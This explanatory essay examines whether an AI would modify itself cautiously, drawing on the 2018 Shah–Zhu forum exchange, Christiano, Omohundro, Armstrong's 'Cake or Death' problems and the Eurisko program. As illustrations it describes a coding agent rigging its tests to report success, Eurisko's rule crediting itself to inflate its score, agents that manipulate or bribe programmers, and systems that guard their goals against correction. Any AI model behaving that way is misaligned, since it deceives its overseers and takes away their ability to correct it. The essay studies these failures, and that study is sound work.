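# Whether an AI system would learn on its own to modify itself cautiously

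## What self-modification is and how the disagreement arose

An AI system modifies itself when it chooses to change its own code, weights, training or surrounding software. A system that improves itself might improve quickly, since each version could help design the next. But a system that changes itself badly could stop working or start pursuing something its designers never intended, and the change might also damage its ability to spot mistakes.

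Researchers disagree about whether a capable system would modify itself cautiously without being told to. Some expect that a system able to reason about the world and its own construction would see the danger and act carefully. Others think the danger is hard to see without a theory that the system will not have when it first needs one. A third approach is to write the rules beforehand and leave nothing to the system's judgment.

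### What a system could change

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to what the engineers want. Ordinary code runs the network, and other code trains it. A system with access to its own weights could in principle edit them directly. But nobody can tell by inspection what changing one weight among billions will do, so the system would more plausibly choose some examples and start another round of training on them.

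Much of what a modern system does depends on things outside the network. A scaffold of prompts, tools and code turns a language model (a network that produces text) into an agent, which can take a series of actions towards a goal. Many agents also keep a memory of notes that they read back in later sessions. A note to skip the slow tests would change an agent's later behaviour, just as an edit to its code would. A successor is either the system that results from a modification or a new system that an AI builds to carry on its work. Building a new system raises much the same problem as modifying the old one, because in both cases the present system has to judge how a different one will behave.

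These changes differ in how easy they are to inspect and reverse. An edit to a scaffold is readable text and quick to undo. New weights are opaque, but a saved copy of the old ones will restore the former system, as long as a person or AI system still sees a reason to use it. A successor already running on other people's machines may be impossible to recall.

Coding agents are an everyday example. In March 2026 Simon Willison, who blogs about programming with language models, described them as agents that can both write and execute code, citing Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI as popular examples. The scaffold of such an agent is itself a program, stored in a folder on a computer. Suppose the owner points the agent at that folder and asks it to make the program faster. The agent finds that it spends much of its time running tests after every edit, so it rewrites that step. This counts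 as self-modification because the agent chose the change, even though the owner chose the aim. If the new code contains a typo, the agent will fail to start next time and the owner will see the problem at once. But if the new code reports success whenever the tests take too long, nothing visibly breaks. The agent runs faster and its later edits pass more easily, including faulty ones that the old step would have stopped.

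A more careful agent would test a change on a copy of its program before altering the original. It would duplicate the program's folder, edit the copy, and run it in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It would then give the copy some old tasks, compare the results with its own, and adopt the change only if they held up.

If the owner doesn't want to rely on the agent to think of this, they could impose a protocol, which is a rule that designers set in advance about which self-modifications the system may make. A protocol can be as simple as a list of files the agent may and may not edit. A fuller one includes an acceptance test, which admits or rejects each proposed change. The test can err by admitting a harmful or useless change (a false acceptance) or by rejecting one that would have helped (a missed improvement).

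An example with invented numbers shows how making a test less likely to reject good modifications can make it more likely to accept bad ones. Suppose the owner requires a modified agent to complete all 200 old tasks. Such agents vary from run to run. If a modified agent has a 1 percent chance of failing any given task, it will complete all 200 only about 13 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). This protocol is too strict, because it rejects roughly seven in eight such agents even if the existing agent fails twice as often. Lowering the requirement to 190 tasks lets nearly all of them through, but is too lax to reliably catch a change that permanently breaks five tasks. Such a change will usually pass, even though those five tasks might be the ones that check whether the agent can still restore an earlier version of itself.

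An owner could also forbid self-modification outright. A system that found a fault in itself could then only report it. Such a ban is hard to define, because any learning changes something inside the system, and somebody must decide which changes the ban covers.

### The exchange of 2018

The question of whether an AI would learn on its own to modify itself cautiously took its present form in mid-2018, in the comments on a post by Alex Zhu on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Zhu proposed a new way to describe the purpose of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of reasoning agents. His term was zero-shot reasoning, meaning getting novel, complex reasoning right the first time, with justified high confidence. One of his examples was an AI that builds a spacecraft and lands it on Mars after observing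 Earth for a single day. Zhu held that an AI that repeatedly improves itself needs roughly this kind of assurance, closer to what a proof provides than to what comes from searching for objections at length and finding none.

Rohin Shah summarised the post and disagreed with it in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018), his digest of work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He gave nearly the same reply in the comments. He thought a system should be very careful about changing itself, but that it could generally evaluate a change after making it, without a formal proof, because a bad change would probably degrade performance and the system would notice and undo it. He acknowledged that this would fail dramatically if a change drastically altered the system's behaviour.

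A commenter asked whether the reply held even for changes to how a system makes or evaluates its own modifications, and mentioned Eurisko, an early program whose changes to itself had crippled it until its programmer noticed and restarted it. This is a weak point in the reply, because a system relies on some part of itself to notice and undo bad changes, and a modification can alter that part. Shah agreed that such changes call for extra care but thought this would be easy, because the system could make a modified copy of itself and see what the copy tends to do on a set of problems where the change should help or hurt.

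The two turned out to have different systems in mind. Shah thought the commenter was imagining researchers who add a self-modification routine that lets an AI rewrite its source code freely. He was imagining researchers who hardly think about self-modification and build a system that can learn general tasks, which might include improving itself. The commenter did expect some safeguards, just as multicellular animals could not have survived without ways of correcting cancers. But the commenter was worried precisely because researchers might give the subject little thought, and the problem seemed unlikely to be solved well by accident.

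Shah answered that this might be their whole disagreement. Like the commenter, he was pessimistic about any system in which researchers built a protocol for self-modification. The protocol would either be too lax and allow the problems the commenter feared, or be so strict that self-modification never happened. He expected self-modification to emerge instead from a general reasoner that understood its own composition. Such a system could work out that changing a part of itself would change its behaviour and might compromise its ability to fix later problems, so it should be very careful and try the change on a copy in a sandbox.

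The commenter called this a "double crux", a forum term for a disputed point that would change either party's mind about the larger question if they changed their mind about it. The commenter was inclined to think that reasoning correctly about self-modification takes a potentially complicated theory, and that a general reasoner would not realise it needed one as soon as it could modify itself or create a successor. It might think a change affected only its actions when it also affected its values. Or it might approve each change for reasons that looked sound, even though a policy of approving changes for such reasons led to disaster.

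Another comment endorsed this for "sufficiently complex" modifications, though its writer was enormously uncertain about how complex they had to be and unsure whether people ever change themselves in such complex ways. The writer thought that the first artificial general intelligences (systems with roughly human breadth of ability) might do so, and that systems in the middle of a very rapid rise in capability most likely would. Shah accepted that his own view also depended on this point, but objected that the others were portraying the AI as far less sensible than a human. He added that they seemed to mean different things by "self-modification", but was not sure this mattered much.

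Shah's remark about protocols is an assertion, and it does not apply to a protocol whose standard is strict enough to keep out the harmful changes and loose enough to admit a fair number of useful ones. Better tests might well supply such a standard for the coding agent with its 200 tasks, but it is much less clear that any test would do so for a change to an AI's values. Shah also expected a system to catch its own bad changes if the AI was cautious enough, which he distinguished from the researchers being cautious. His reassurance about bugs therefore depends on the AI being cautious, which the commenter doubted.

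### Whether ordinary training counts

The difference over the word began with gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights in training. Write *w* for the weights and *L*(*w*) for the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the ones the engineers want. Each step replaces the weights by

*w*′ = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

where ∇*L*(*w*) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small positive number that controls the size of the step. The training program repeats this a very large number of times, usually on a fresh handful of examples at each step.

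Gradient descent already looked like modification without oversight to the commenter, who asked what checks anyone puts on it as it alters a model's parameters. The commenter expected researchers to remain as lax when they developed bolder variations. Shah did not count gradient descent as self-modification, because the system does not choose it. Engineers choose the loss, the examples and when to begin. In his view, it might qualify if a system learned a policy for when to run gradient descent on itself and on which training data. The commenter then raised meta-learning, in which engineers train a system on many tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly. Shah thought this was not self-modification either, because existing meta-learning systems had learned how to perform a task but had not learned how to learn.

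Shah's narrower usage suits the question of caution better, because caution is a quality of choices and a network that has made no choices can't be called careful or careless. But it excludes most of the evidence. If ordinary training counts as self-modification, every network ever trained is an example. Those examples show that unchecked changes to weights commonly produce working systems, and that developers are content to make millions of such changes without inspecting them individually. Under Shah's usage, the relevant cases are only those in which a system could decide whether and how to alter its scaffold, memory, training data or weights. The participants in 2018 had few such cases and relied on analogies, mostly to humans.

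Evidence from ordinary training is still somewhat relevant under the narrow definition, because it can show how a faulty component affects a system regardless of who introduced the fault. Shah used it this way when he cited OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and still played well after training with a serious bug. In the same newsletter issue, he remarked that it was "not encouraging for safety" that the bug had not prevented success against human players. Both readings are fair, because a fault that does little damage to performance is mild by that measure but may also go undetected if people only watch performance.

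Some cases are hard to classify. An agent that selects which records of its work go into its next round of training is choosing a change to itself, even if engineers run the training. A language model whose published text later ends up in a newer model's training data has probably not chosen such a change. When an AI drafts a change to its own training code and an engineer approves it, both make the choice, and a good outcome may result more from the engineer's caution than from the AI's.

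### Three separate questions

The 2018 comments combine several predictions that could come true or fail independently. One concerns whether self-modification will appear without anyone building it in. Shah thought it could, as one more task for a general system, while the commenter expected programmers to include a routine for it as a matter of course. A system might also reason very well but never modify itself, because it lacks either access or a reason to.

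Whether a system that modifies itself will do so cautiously is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on timing. The commenter's claim was about the period just after a system gains the ability to modify itself, so the system could still come to understand the danger later. For example, a coding agent might edit its own scaffold in place until a bad change makes it crash, then learn to edit a copy instead. It would have become cautious, but what happened before then would depend on whether its first bad change was the kind that causes a crash.

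The third question is whether the caution will be enough. An agent could test every change on a copy first, compare the results honestly, and still adopt a modification that causes harm only in circumstances the test left out. Evidence that systems test their changes therefore supports Shah on the second question but doesn't settle the third. Similarly, if a system ruins itself through a routine its programmers supplied, that is a reason to distrust such routines, but only weak evidence about what a general reasoner would do.

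Shah argues that a general reasoner which understands its own construction will recognise the danger of changing itself and take adequate precautions, including trials on copies. The commenter thinks that adequate precautions depend on a theory of self-modification, and that when the system first becomes able to change itself, it will probably lack this theory and will not know that it lacks it. Zhu argues that precautions are not enough, and that before an AI repeatedly improves itself, it should be able to show, by something like proof, that each change is sound. Protocol designers would impose an external rule that allows a change only if a proof or test results support it. Shah objects that any such rule will allow too much or too little.

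## The case that general reasoning brings its own caution

Shah's prediction doesn't require the system to have a special skill in self-modification. Anyone who can run a large engineering project knows that changing one part of a complicated machine may break another, and that keeping a backup is wise. A system with the same general competence would know this too, and could apply it to itself if it also knew that it was a complicated machine.

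Suppose the coding agent with the slow tests reasons in this way. It predicts that without the test step, more faulty edits would survive, including faulty edits to its own program. The agent could still find and fix a mistake in how it formats its reports, but a change to the test step might leave it unable to find or fix mistakes, so it has a reason to take far more care over that change. It edits a copy of its program and tries the copy on slow tasks, where the change should help, and on tasks with deliberate faults, where the change might hurt. If the copy lets the faults through, the agent drops the idea or looks for another way to save time.

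An agent can also leave alone any part of its program whose purpose it can't work out, and will often lose only a little speed by doing so. Gaps in its understanding would then do little harm, as long as it can tell where they are.

### A tool for modifying humans

Shah made this last point by asking the commenter whether they would trust themselves with a tool for modifying humans. He was reasonably confident that such a tool would help him, or at least not harm him, since he might decide not to use it. He thought an AI would have a much easier task because it can run experiments on copies of itself.

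The commenter replied that it depended on the tool. They would probably not trust themselves with a set of rules for moving cells around the body or altering their properties, because they could not foresee the consequences. They would probably accept a dial that set IQ, or dials for the strength of various motivations, although moving outside the normal range would carry significant risks. For example, some genes that raise intelligence probably also raise the risk of brain cancer, and turning the dial might do the same. The commenter would take such risks "because we live in weird times".

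Shah answered that a person who couldn't foresee the effects of moving cells would not use the tool, or would do a lot of research first. He later said that he could make a better human with high confidence if he understood the tool reasonably well and could test things before committing.

The commenter's answer about the cells supports Shah, because a general reasoner considered a powerful tool, saw that it couldn't predict the results, and declined to use it. The dial is a harder case for his view. Turning it would presumably alter many cells too, but only someone who knows a little biology would think to worry about cancer. A training program also has settings with simple names, and changing one of them can alter every weight in a network. An AI that would never edit its weights directly might change such a setting without much thought.

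The commenter also gave the example of parents who print their future children's genomes instead of leaving them to chance. The commenter would use this technology but didn't think it was much safer, because many people making similar choices could cause systematic problems. An AI that runs as thousands of copies faces a similar risk. It can easily test a change on one copy, but if it wrongly approves the change, all the copies may adopt it.

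### Bugs that show themselves

Shah also argued from how ordinary bugs behave. In his example, engineers derive an equation but lose a minus sign in a term that is usually small. The program then computes a slightly wrong value and learns less efficiently, and somebody notices and, with luck, fixes the mistake. His public example was OpenAI Five, which had begun to defeat amateur teams when OpenAI (2018) announced it. *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, written by a forum user, quotes the company's comparison between a training run of the code that beat those amateurs and a run of a version with several bugs fixed. One of the bugs had given the networks a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level a character could reach. This kind of training teaches a network to increase its reward, so the bug penalized the networks for something that good play tends to bring about.

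In this case, a system trained on a seriously faulty reward still played well. Jsevillamol contrasted this with a common belief that small errors in specifying a goal grow as a system optimises. Jsevillamol called the case "hardly conclusive" and suggested experiments that would deliberately distort a reward to see how much it can be distorted before behaviour breaks down.

The example is better evidence for Shah than a crash or a slow calculation would be, because the reward was the nearest thing the networks had to a goal. But the mistake was found and fixed by people who knew what the reward was supposed to be, and networks trained under the penalty had no basis for detecting the error. A system that modifies itself would have to find and fix such mistakes on its own, so it would need a standard of good performance that doesn't depend on the component it is changing. Dota 2 provides one,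 since one team wins, but many of the things people might want from an AI have no measure nearly as clear. The penalty may also have mattered little simply because many games end before any character reaches level 25.

The commenter suspected that the serious bugs which training survives are mostly pairs that cancel out. The example was a program that carries out gradient ascent by mistake, climbing where it should descend, but works anyway because the objective also has the wrong sign. In the notation used earlier, the correct step is *w*′ = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*). If one programmer types a plus for the minus and another has passed the program −*L* instead of *L*, the step becomes

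*w*′ = *w* + η∇(−*L*)(*w*) = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

and training proceeds exactly as it should. If somebody then corrects the plus sign and leaves the loss as it is, the step becomes

*w*′ = *w* − η∇(−*L*)(*w*) = *w* + η∇*L*(*w*)

and the network gets steadily worse. The commenter did not find it heartening that training could succeed on these terms.

Shah said he wouldn't change his mind much even if the commenter was right about the pairs, because a program with only one of the two faults would do no harm and would fail so obviously that people would notice very quickly. The commenter answered that fixing only one fault was the worry, and pointed to a forum essay about how reasoning can remove the habits that had kept a bad belief harmless. Shah replied that he was talking about that same case, and that whoever fixed only one fault would notice immediately and then either restore it or find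 the other. He expected self-modification by a cautious AI to go the same way in general.

Shah is surely right about the flipped signs. The loss starts to climb as soon as training resumes, and restoring a saved copy of the weights undoes the damage. But other pairs of faults would behave differently. Suppose the coding agent's program has a routine for deleting old backups, and a typo makes it delete all of them. A second fault denies the routine permission to delete anything, so the backups are safe. When the agent finds and repairs the permission fault, the routine deletes every backup. The agent still completes its tasks exactly as before, so nobody learns of the loss until a later change goes wrong. A trial on a copy would have caught this only if one of the trial problems involved restoring a backup. Shah's remedy was to return to the version with both faults, but that version was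 among the deleted backups.

In his newsletter, Shah traced Zhu's worry to a picture of an AI that maximises a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), where changes to the AI are especially likely to push that function in a random direction. He agreed that people should probably worry about such a system. But he didn't expect powerful systems to look like explicit maximisers, so he thought a bad change would usually just degrade performance.

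### A successor as something to estimate

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, comes to a similar conclusion without relying on how bugs behave. In an essay on the website Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he asks the reader to imagine an agent *A* that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. Call its utility function, which is also ours, *U*. The agent is thinking about an outcome that includes another agent, *B*, which might be a new design or a later version of *A*. To decide whether *B* should exist, *A* needs the expected value of *U* given that it does:

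E[*U* | *B* exists]

The value of a successor is an empirical quantity like any other. If *A* is as good at estimating as people are, it won't predictably set this value too high or too low. It will recognise that a successor which also maximises *U* tends to be good, and it will lower its estimate for any flaws in proportion to the harm they do.

Christiano's essay is a reply to MIRI's search for ways an agent could formally trust its own reasoning. He thinks a human-level reasoner would treat self-improvement as one case of deciding under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows, such as the result of a long calculation nobody has done yet. If so, researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to the AI.

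Christiano doesn't take very seriously the concern that an AI might be too careless in designing a successor. He argues that if the AI has well-calibrated beliefs and shares our values, it will by construction strike the right balance between reliability and efficiency. Its beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 2 percent chance happen about 2 percent of the time.

Some invented figures show how this would produce caution. Suppose a change brings a benefit of 10 if it is sound, but has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault that does harm of 1,000. Adopting it at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or −10.2. A trial on a copy uses resources worth 1, passes every sound change and catches nine faults in ten, so trying the change first is worth 9.8 − 0.002 × 1,000 − 1, or 6.8. The system therefore runs the trial without being told to. If the fault would do harm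 of only 50, adopting the change at once is worth 8.8 and trying it first 8.7, so the system skips the trial. Across the two cases, this reasoning does slightly better than a fixed rule of always running a trial and much better than a rule of never running one.

Another concern is that the AI might be careful enough but too slow. The confidence it needs could be so hard to reach that responsible developers fall behind competitors who let their systems' values change. Christiano replies that people can delegate this problem too, because, he argues, an AI with human-level reasoning is as good as a human at judging whether a system is reliable and at building one that is. His intuition is that people wouldn't save much time by doing the work in advance.

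Christiano is also sceptical that an AI would permanently lack a valid pattern of reasoning because its designers left it out. The concern is that the AI would regard the pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too, so the omission could become permanent. He argues that an effective reasoner that wants to predict the world will tend to accept whatever patterns of reasoning lead to correct predictions. People seem to have arrived at the rules of logic and mathematics similarly, by arguing about them and fitting them to the facts. People also trust their own judgment, to the extent that they do, because they have seen it turn out well.

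The commenter claims that reasoning about self-modification requires a theory that a general reasoner won't know it needs. If Christiano is right, a system without the theory would make wrong predictions about its own changes, notice the errors, and improve its reasoning. This works as long as the early errors are small enough for the system to survive and visible enough for it to learn from.

### Bugs that hide themselves

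Christiano worries most about errors that would stay hidden, presumably because the resulting AI would have a motive to conceal them, but he expects such errors to be rare. The bug would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing what it optimises, and few mistakes would do both. He compares this with a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data beyond the space set aside for it. An overflow doesn't normally rewrite the program in some subtle way unless an attacker has arranged it, and AI design generally has no attacker. Christiano grants that a small mistake might turn a well-behaved agent into a hostile one, but designers can favour designs in which a mistake produces something that doesn't work or is obviously malign.

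Christiano adds that earlier versions of a system can watch their successors. A successor that meant to deceive them would have to calculate when deception was worth the risk, and they could monitor that calculation. An unforeseen situation might confuse one supervisory system but is unlikely to confuse several different ones at once. The older system is especially well placed to oversee the new one when a change brings only a small gain, since it can consider the new system's arguments and evaluate its finished work. Christiano thinks the whole process would take perhaps tens of changes, though others dispute that figure.

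Monitoring works better when the supervisors differ from one another. If three supervisors each miss one fault in ten, independently, all three will miss the same fault only once in a thousand. If they share the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in ten, and the second and third add nothing. Older versions of one system are likely to share blind spots because they come from much the same code and training. To monitor the calculation behind a deception, somebody would also have to find it inside a network whose weights are opaque.

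Christiano's claim that AI design has no adversary may not hold either, because an adversary that could exploit a small bug might arise inside the system. Shah allowed that "adversarial subprocesses", parts of a system that come to pursue their own aims, might exploit bugs. Zhu, who called them daemons, said they worried him more than utility functions drifting at random. Shah thought they needed research specifically on them and did not expect formal proof to deal with them.

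### Why a system would guard its goals

The argument so far assumes that a system wants to be careful. Steve Omohundro offered a reason why nearly any goal-directed system would. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argues that goal-seeking systems will be driven to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will in turn be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He expects almost all of them to then protect those functions from modification and the systems that measure utility from corruption.

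A system judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has at the time. Suppose an AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible considers becoming one that wants to compose music. The composer would prove fewer theorems, so the AI rejects the change, however satisfied the composer would be. For the same reason, it has reason to reject changes that might alter its goals by accident, and to check beforehand whether a change might do so. Omohundro allows for exceptional systems that will want to change their utility functions. One can imagine a system whose enemies threaten something it values. If it stopped valuing that thing and they knew it, the threat would no longer work.

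Caution that comes from a system's own reasoning would be more durable than a restraint imposed by someone else. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagined a system that feels nauseous whenever it changes its source code. The system would treat the nausea as another problem to solve, perhaps by building other agents to run the modified computations, or by adding a layer on top of its basic program and making all its changes there. He thought it hopeless to try to stop such systems from improving themselves. By contrast, a system that tests its changes because a bad one would set back its own goals has no motive to evade the test.

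Zhu accepted part of this. He suspected that superintelligent systems would generally find it useful to become good at reasoning correctly the first time, whatever their goals. But he didn't trust a system to develop this skill before it made a fatal mistake.

Omohundro's argument gives Shah a reason why a system would be cautious, but it fits poorly with Shah's view of bugs. Shah felt safe about bugs partly because he didn't expect powerful systems to be explicit maximisers of a utility function, whereas Omohundro expects self-improvement to push systems towards becoming just that. Using both arguments requires holding that a system can care about keeping its goals long before it becomes a maximiser, which is possible but needs its own argument.

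### Calibration and shared values

Christiano starts by assuming that his agent is well calibrated and shares our values. The earlier invented figures illustrate what happens without either.

Suppose first that the system is miscalibrated and believes the chance of a fault that would lose 1,000 is 0.05 percent, when it is still 2 percent. It calculates that adopting the change at once is worth about 9.5 and trying it on a copy about 8.9, so it skips the trial. The real expected result is −10.2. The system applied the right rule to a wrong probability, and applying the rule would not reveal the error.

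A system could be well calibrated overall and still misjudge the risk of modifying itself, because its accuracy on thousands of routine edits could hide errors about a few serious ones. Forecasters become calibrated by making predictions and finding out what happened. An AI that edits its scaffold every day would soon have a long record of which edits made it faster. It would have a much shorter record, or none, of changes that altered its goals or its ability to detect errors, where a wrong estimate would do the most harm.

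However, Christiano's argument only requires the agent to estimate as well as we do, not to be perfectly calibrated. If it does, letting the AI judge its own changes is no more dangerous than having equally able people judge them. This is useful for deciding what to delegate, but it doesn't show that either the people or the AI would judge well enough.

Now suppose that the system is perfectly calibrated but doesn't share our values. It knows that the chance of a fault is 2 percent. A fault would mean a loss of 1,000 for us but only 50 for the system, because most of the harm falls on things it doesn't care about. By its own values, it expects 8.8 from adopting the change immediately and 8.7 from running a trial first, so it skips the trial. The expected result for us is again −10.2, but this time the system has made no error that more intelligence would correct.

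More caution can even make things worse. The coding agent's training might have left it wanting its tests to be reported as passed, when its owner wanted the program to work. It might then think of a change that reports success whenever the tests take too long, try it on a copy, check that reports of success go up and nothing else breaks, save a backup, and only then adopt the change. It would have done everything Shah said a sensible system would do. If it also had Omohundro's drive to protect its utility function, it would resist its owner's attempts to correct what it wants, for the same reason that it guards against accidental changes. Omohundro described this drive in a paper written to show that even systems with harmless goals need careful design to keep them from behaving harmfully.

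Christiano argues that if people build a capable AI that shares their values, self-modification is unlikely to undo that success. He doesn't discuss here how to build such an AI, and he says he would rather work on other parts of the safety problem.

Shah saw much the same difficulty. He told Zhu that if people could learn to reason with the confidence Zhu wanted, a capable AI could too, and that the hard problem was getting it to want to. His answer was to build an AI that helps people do what they want, helps them work out what that is, and keeps learning from them, so that they continue to act as a control on it. He preferred this to an AI that pursues a fixed account of human values. In August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at very roughly 90 percent, even without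 further intervention by people now concerned with the long-term future. One reason was that AI would probably develop gradually enough for researchers to correct systems already in use.

This optimism therefore depends on people being able to correct the AI, as well as on the AI being careful when it modifies itself. If a system accepts correction, its owners have time to find a slight mistake in its goals. But they would have to get the goals right before the system became able to defend them if it guards its goals as Omohundro describes.

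## The case that caution needs a theory the system will not yet have

A system can protect its goals only from changes that it recognises as affecting them. Omohundro's theorem-proving AI refuses to become a composer because it can see how that would change its goals. It would have less reason to refuse a new way of storing unfinished proofs, even if that also altered which results it counted as theorems. To refuse the new storage method, it would need to know how its parts produce its goals and how the change would affect the judgment it would later use to evaluate that change.

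The commenter thought a general reasoner wouldn't know it needed this kind of theory when it first became able to change itself. Engineers can alter a bridge without one because the work doesn't change their idea of what a bridge is for, whereas a system that alters itself might also change its idea of what it is for. Its not knowing that it lacks the theory matters as much as the lack itself, because a system that knew could leave itself alone, as Shah expected a sensible person to do with a tool they didn't understand.

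### Losing the ability to regret a change

The commenter described two ways this could go wrong. In one, the system thinks a change affects only its actions, when it also affects its values. The system suspects the change might lead it to do something bad, but expects that its future self would be disappointed by the result and fix the fault. It doesn't realise that the change will stop its future self from being disappointed.

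Suppose the coding agent keeps a file of notes about what its owner wants, including a note that reports should list every failed test. The agent shortens the file to save time at the start of each session. It expects its reports to become shorter, and plans to restore the detail if it finds in its weekly review that they leave out too much. But it reviews the reports using the same file, which no longer mentions failed tests, so reports that omit them pass.

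A trial on a copy would probably have prevented this. The original agent would still have had the full notes, so it could have read the copy's reports and seen what was missing. It skipped the trial because it thought the change would be easy to reverse. An agent could avoid this mistake without much theory by following the rule that the old version always judges the new one.

That rule is less useful when the harm appears only after the trial ends, because by then the old version will no longer be in charge. It also gives the wrong answer when the old notes are mistaken and the owner wants to correct them, because an agent that judges the correction by the old notes will reject it.

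### Cake or Death

The commenter compared this failure to the "Cake or Death" problems, which Stuart Armstrong devised at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong 2015) studies agents that act on their current values while still learning values from people. In its example, an agent thinks it equally likely that the right thing to do is bake cakes or cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths. It can also ask its programmer which is right, without penalty, and it will fully accept the answer.

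A sound agent chooses the action *a* that gives the largest value of

Σ<sub>*w*</sub> P(*w* | *e*, *a*) Σ<sub>*u*</sub> *u*(*w*) P(*C*(*u*) | *w*)

Here *w* stands for a possible world, *e* for the evidence so far, *u* for a candidate utility function, and *C*(*u*) for the statement that *u* is the correct one. The agent scores each world by the utility functions that are likely to be correct in that world. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and scoring 1 or hearing "death" and scoring 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which has an even chance of being right and so scores an average of 1.5. Asking has the higher average, so the agent asks.

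Armstrong points out that people often replace P(*C*(*u*) | *w*) with P(*C*(*u*) | *e*, *a*), the agent's probability that *u* is correct before it hears the answer. The agent then gives every cake and every death half its value, even in worlds where the programmer has answered. Asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. It correctly predicts that it would obey the answer, but it scores that obedience by its current values. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. He says the error is obvious in such a small example but easy to make without realising it.

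The first formula has its own problem, because it can reward the agent for avoiding a question. Suppose the agent works out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided, cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would instead have schemed to get somebody to say "cake". Armstrong suggests that such an agent might ask questions when people are tired, ask leading questions, offer bribes, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself.

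His first remedy is to require that no action can change the probability the agent expects to give to any utility function:

E[P(*C*(*u*) | *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*))

An agent that knows it will hear "cake" must then favour cake already. But Armstrong shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will learn which is which before it acts. Without further guidance it will make three of whichever is easy and expect to score 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the right choice is the hard one, it will make one of those and score 1, so it would rather not be told. Its behaviour still satisfies the condition, because cake and death remain equally likely overall. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it also holds given any fact *h*:

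E[P(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(*C*(*u*) | *h*)

This is fairly good evidence that the subject takes some theory. Armstrong was deliberately working on the problem, in a case with only two options and a question the agent could ask without penalty, and his first remedy still left a gap. Even the definition of a "world" matters. A reader commenting on his earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, suggested that the second problem seems to disappear if a world includes what the programmer would say if asked, even when the agent never asks.

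It is also a problem for Christiano's argument that a reasoner will learn from its wrong predictions. The agent that avoids the question predicts everything correctly, including what it would do after hearing the answer. The fault is in how it scores the outcomes, which better predictions won't change. However, these agents follow a formula that their designers chose, whereas Shah was thinking of systems that don't explicitly maximise anything. It is unclear whether those systems would have the same problem.

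The comparison with the commenter's failure is also inexact. Armstrong's naive agent foresees that its values will change and resists a correction it should accept, while the commenter's agent doesn't foresee the change and accepts a modification it should refuse. An agent that guards against bad modifications by judging everything by its present values will resist good corrections more often. To avoid both mistakes, it needs some way to tell a legitimate change of values from a corruption.

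Designers could supply part of this. Armstrong proposes an agent that is indifferent to certain changes in its values. It maximises one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. But it is indifferent only to the changes its designers programmed it to accept. Another forum post, *Guarded learning*, describes a way to write the utility function so that an agent judges its future actions by its future values. This works only while the agent can trust its future self's view of which values are correct, and a bad self-modification could destroy that trust.

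### What happened to Eurisko

The commenter's real example was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976. It is best known for designing the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program worked by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb. One rule suggested generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Each rule had a numerical worth of up to 1,000. Lenat stored the rules in the same form as the program's other concepts, so rules could examine and rewrite other rules.

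One of the first rules Eurisko created soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They watched it carefully and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based partly on interviews with Lenat, reports that the rule did nothing useful.

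Shah expected that a bad change would usually degrade performance and that the system would notice. In this case, the program's own measure of performance went up, and it was people who noticed. They found this sort of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat, the programmer, eventually imposed a simple protocol by putting a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

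A second incident ended well by luck. Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko did catch some mistakes. It once tried to generalise a rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for whether the rule might be relevant. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version, and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Unlike the cheating rule, which had written itself into the records Eurisko used to judge it, this rule left the records alone, so its failures showed up in them.

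Eurisko was much worse at changing its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next. Lenat had made this code accessible so that the program could improve it, but the attempts always led to bugs. He blamed this partly on the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko did far better with short pieces of code when it had a record of what each was for, what form it should take and roughly how long it should run.

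Lenat's paper describes something similar to the breakdown and restart that the commenter remembered, but not that event itself. While experimenting with Lisp, the language it was written in, Eurisko learned to overwrite part of a basic kind of data, which destroyed its own working environment. Lenat found this hard to prevent. Johnson mentions "mutant" rules that did little except trigger themselves, which trapped the program in an endless loop.

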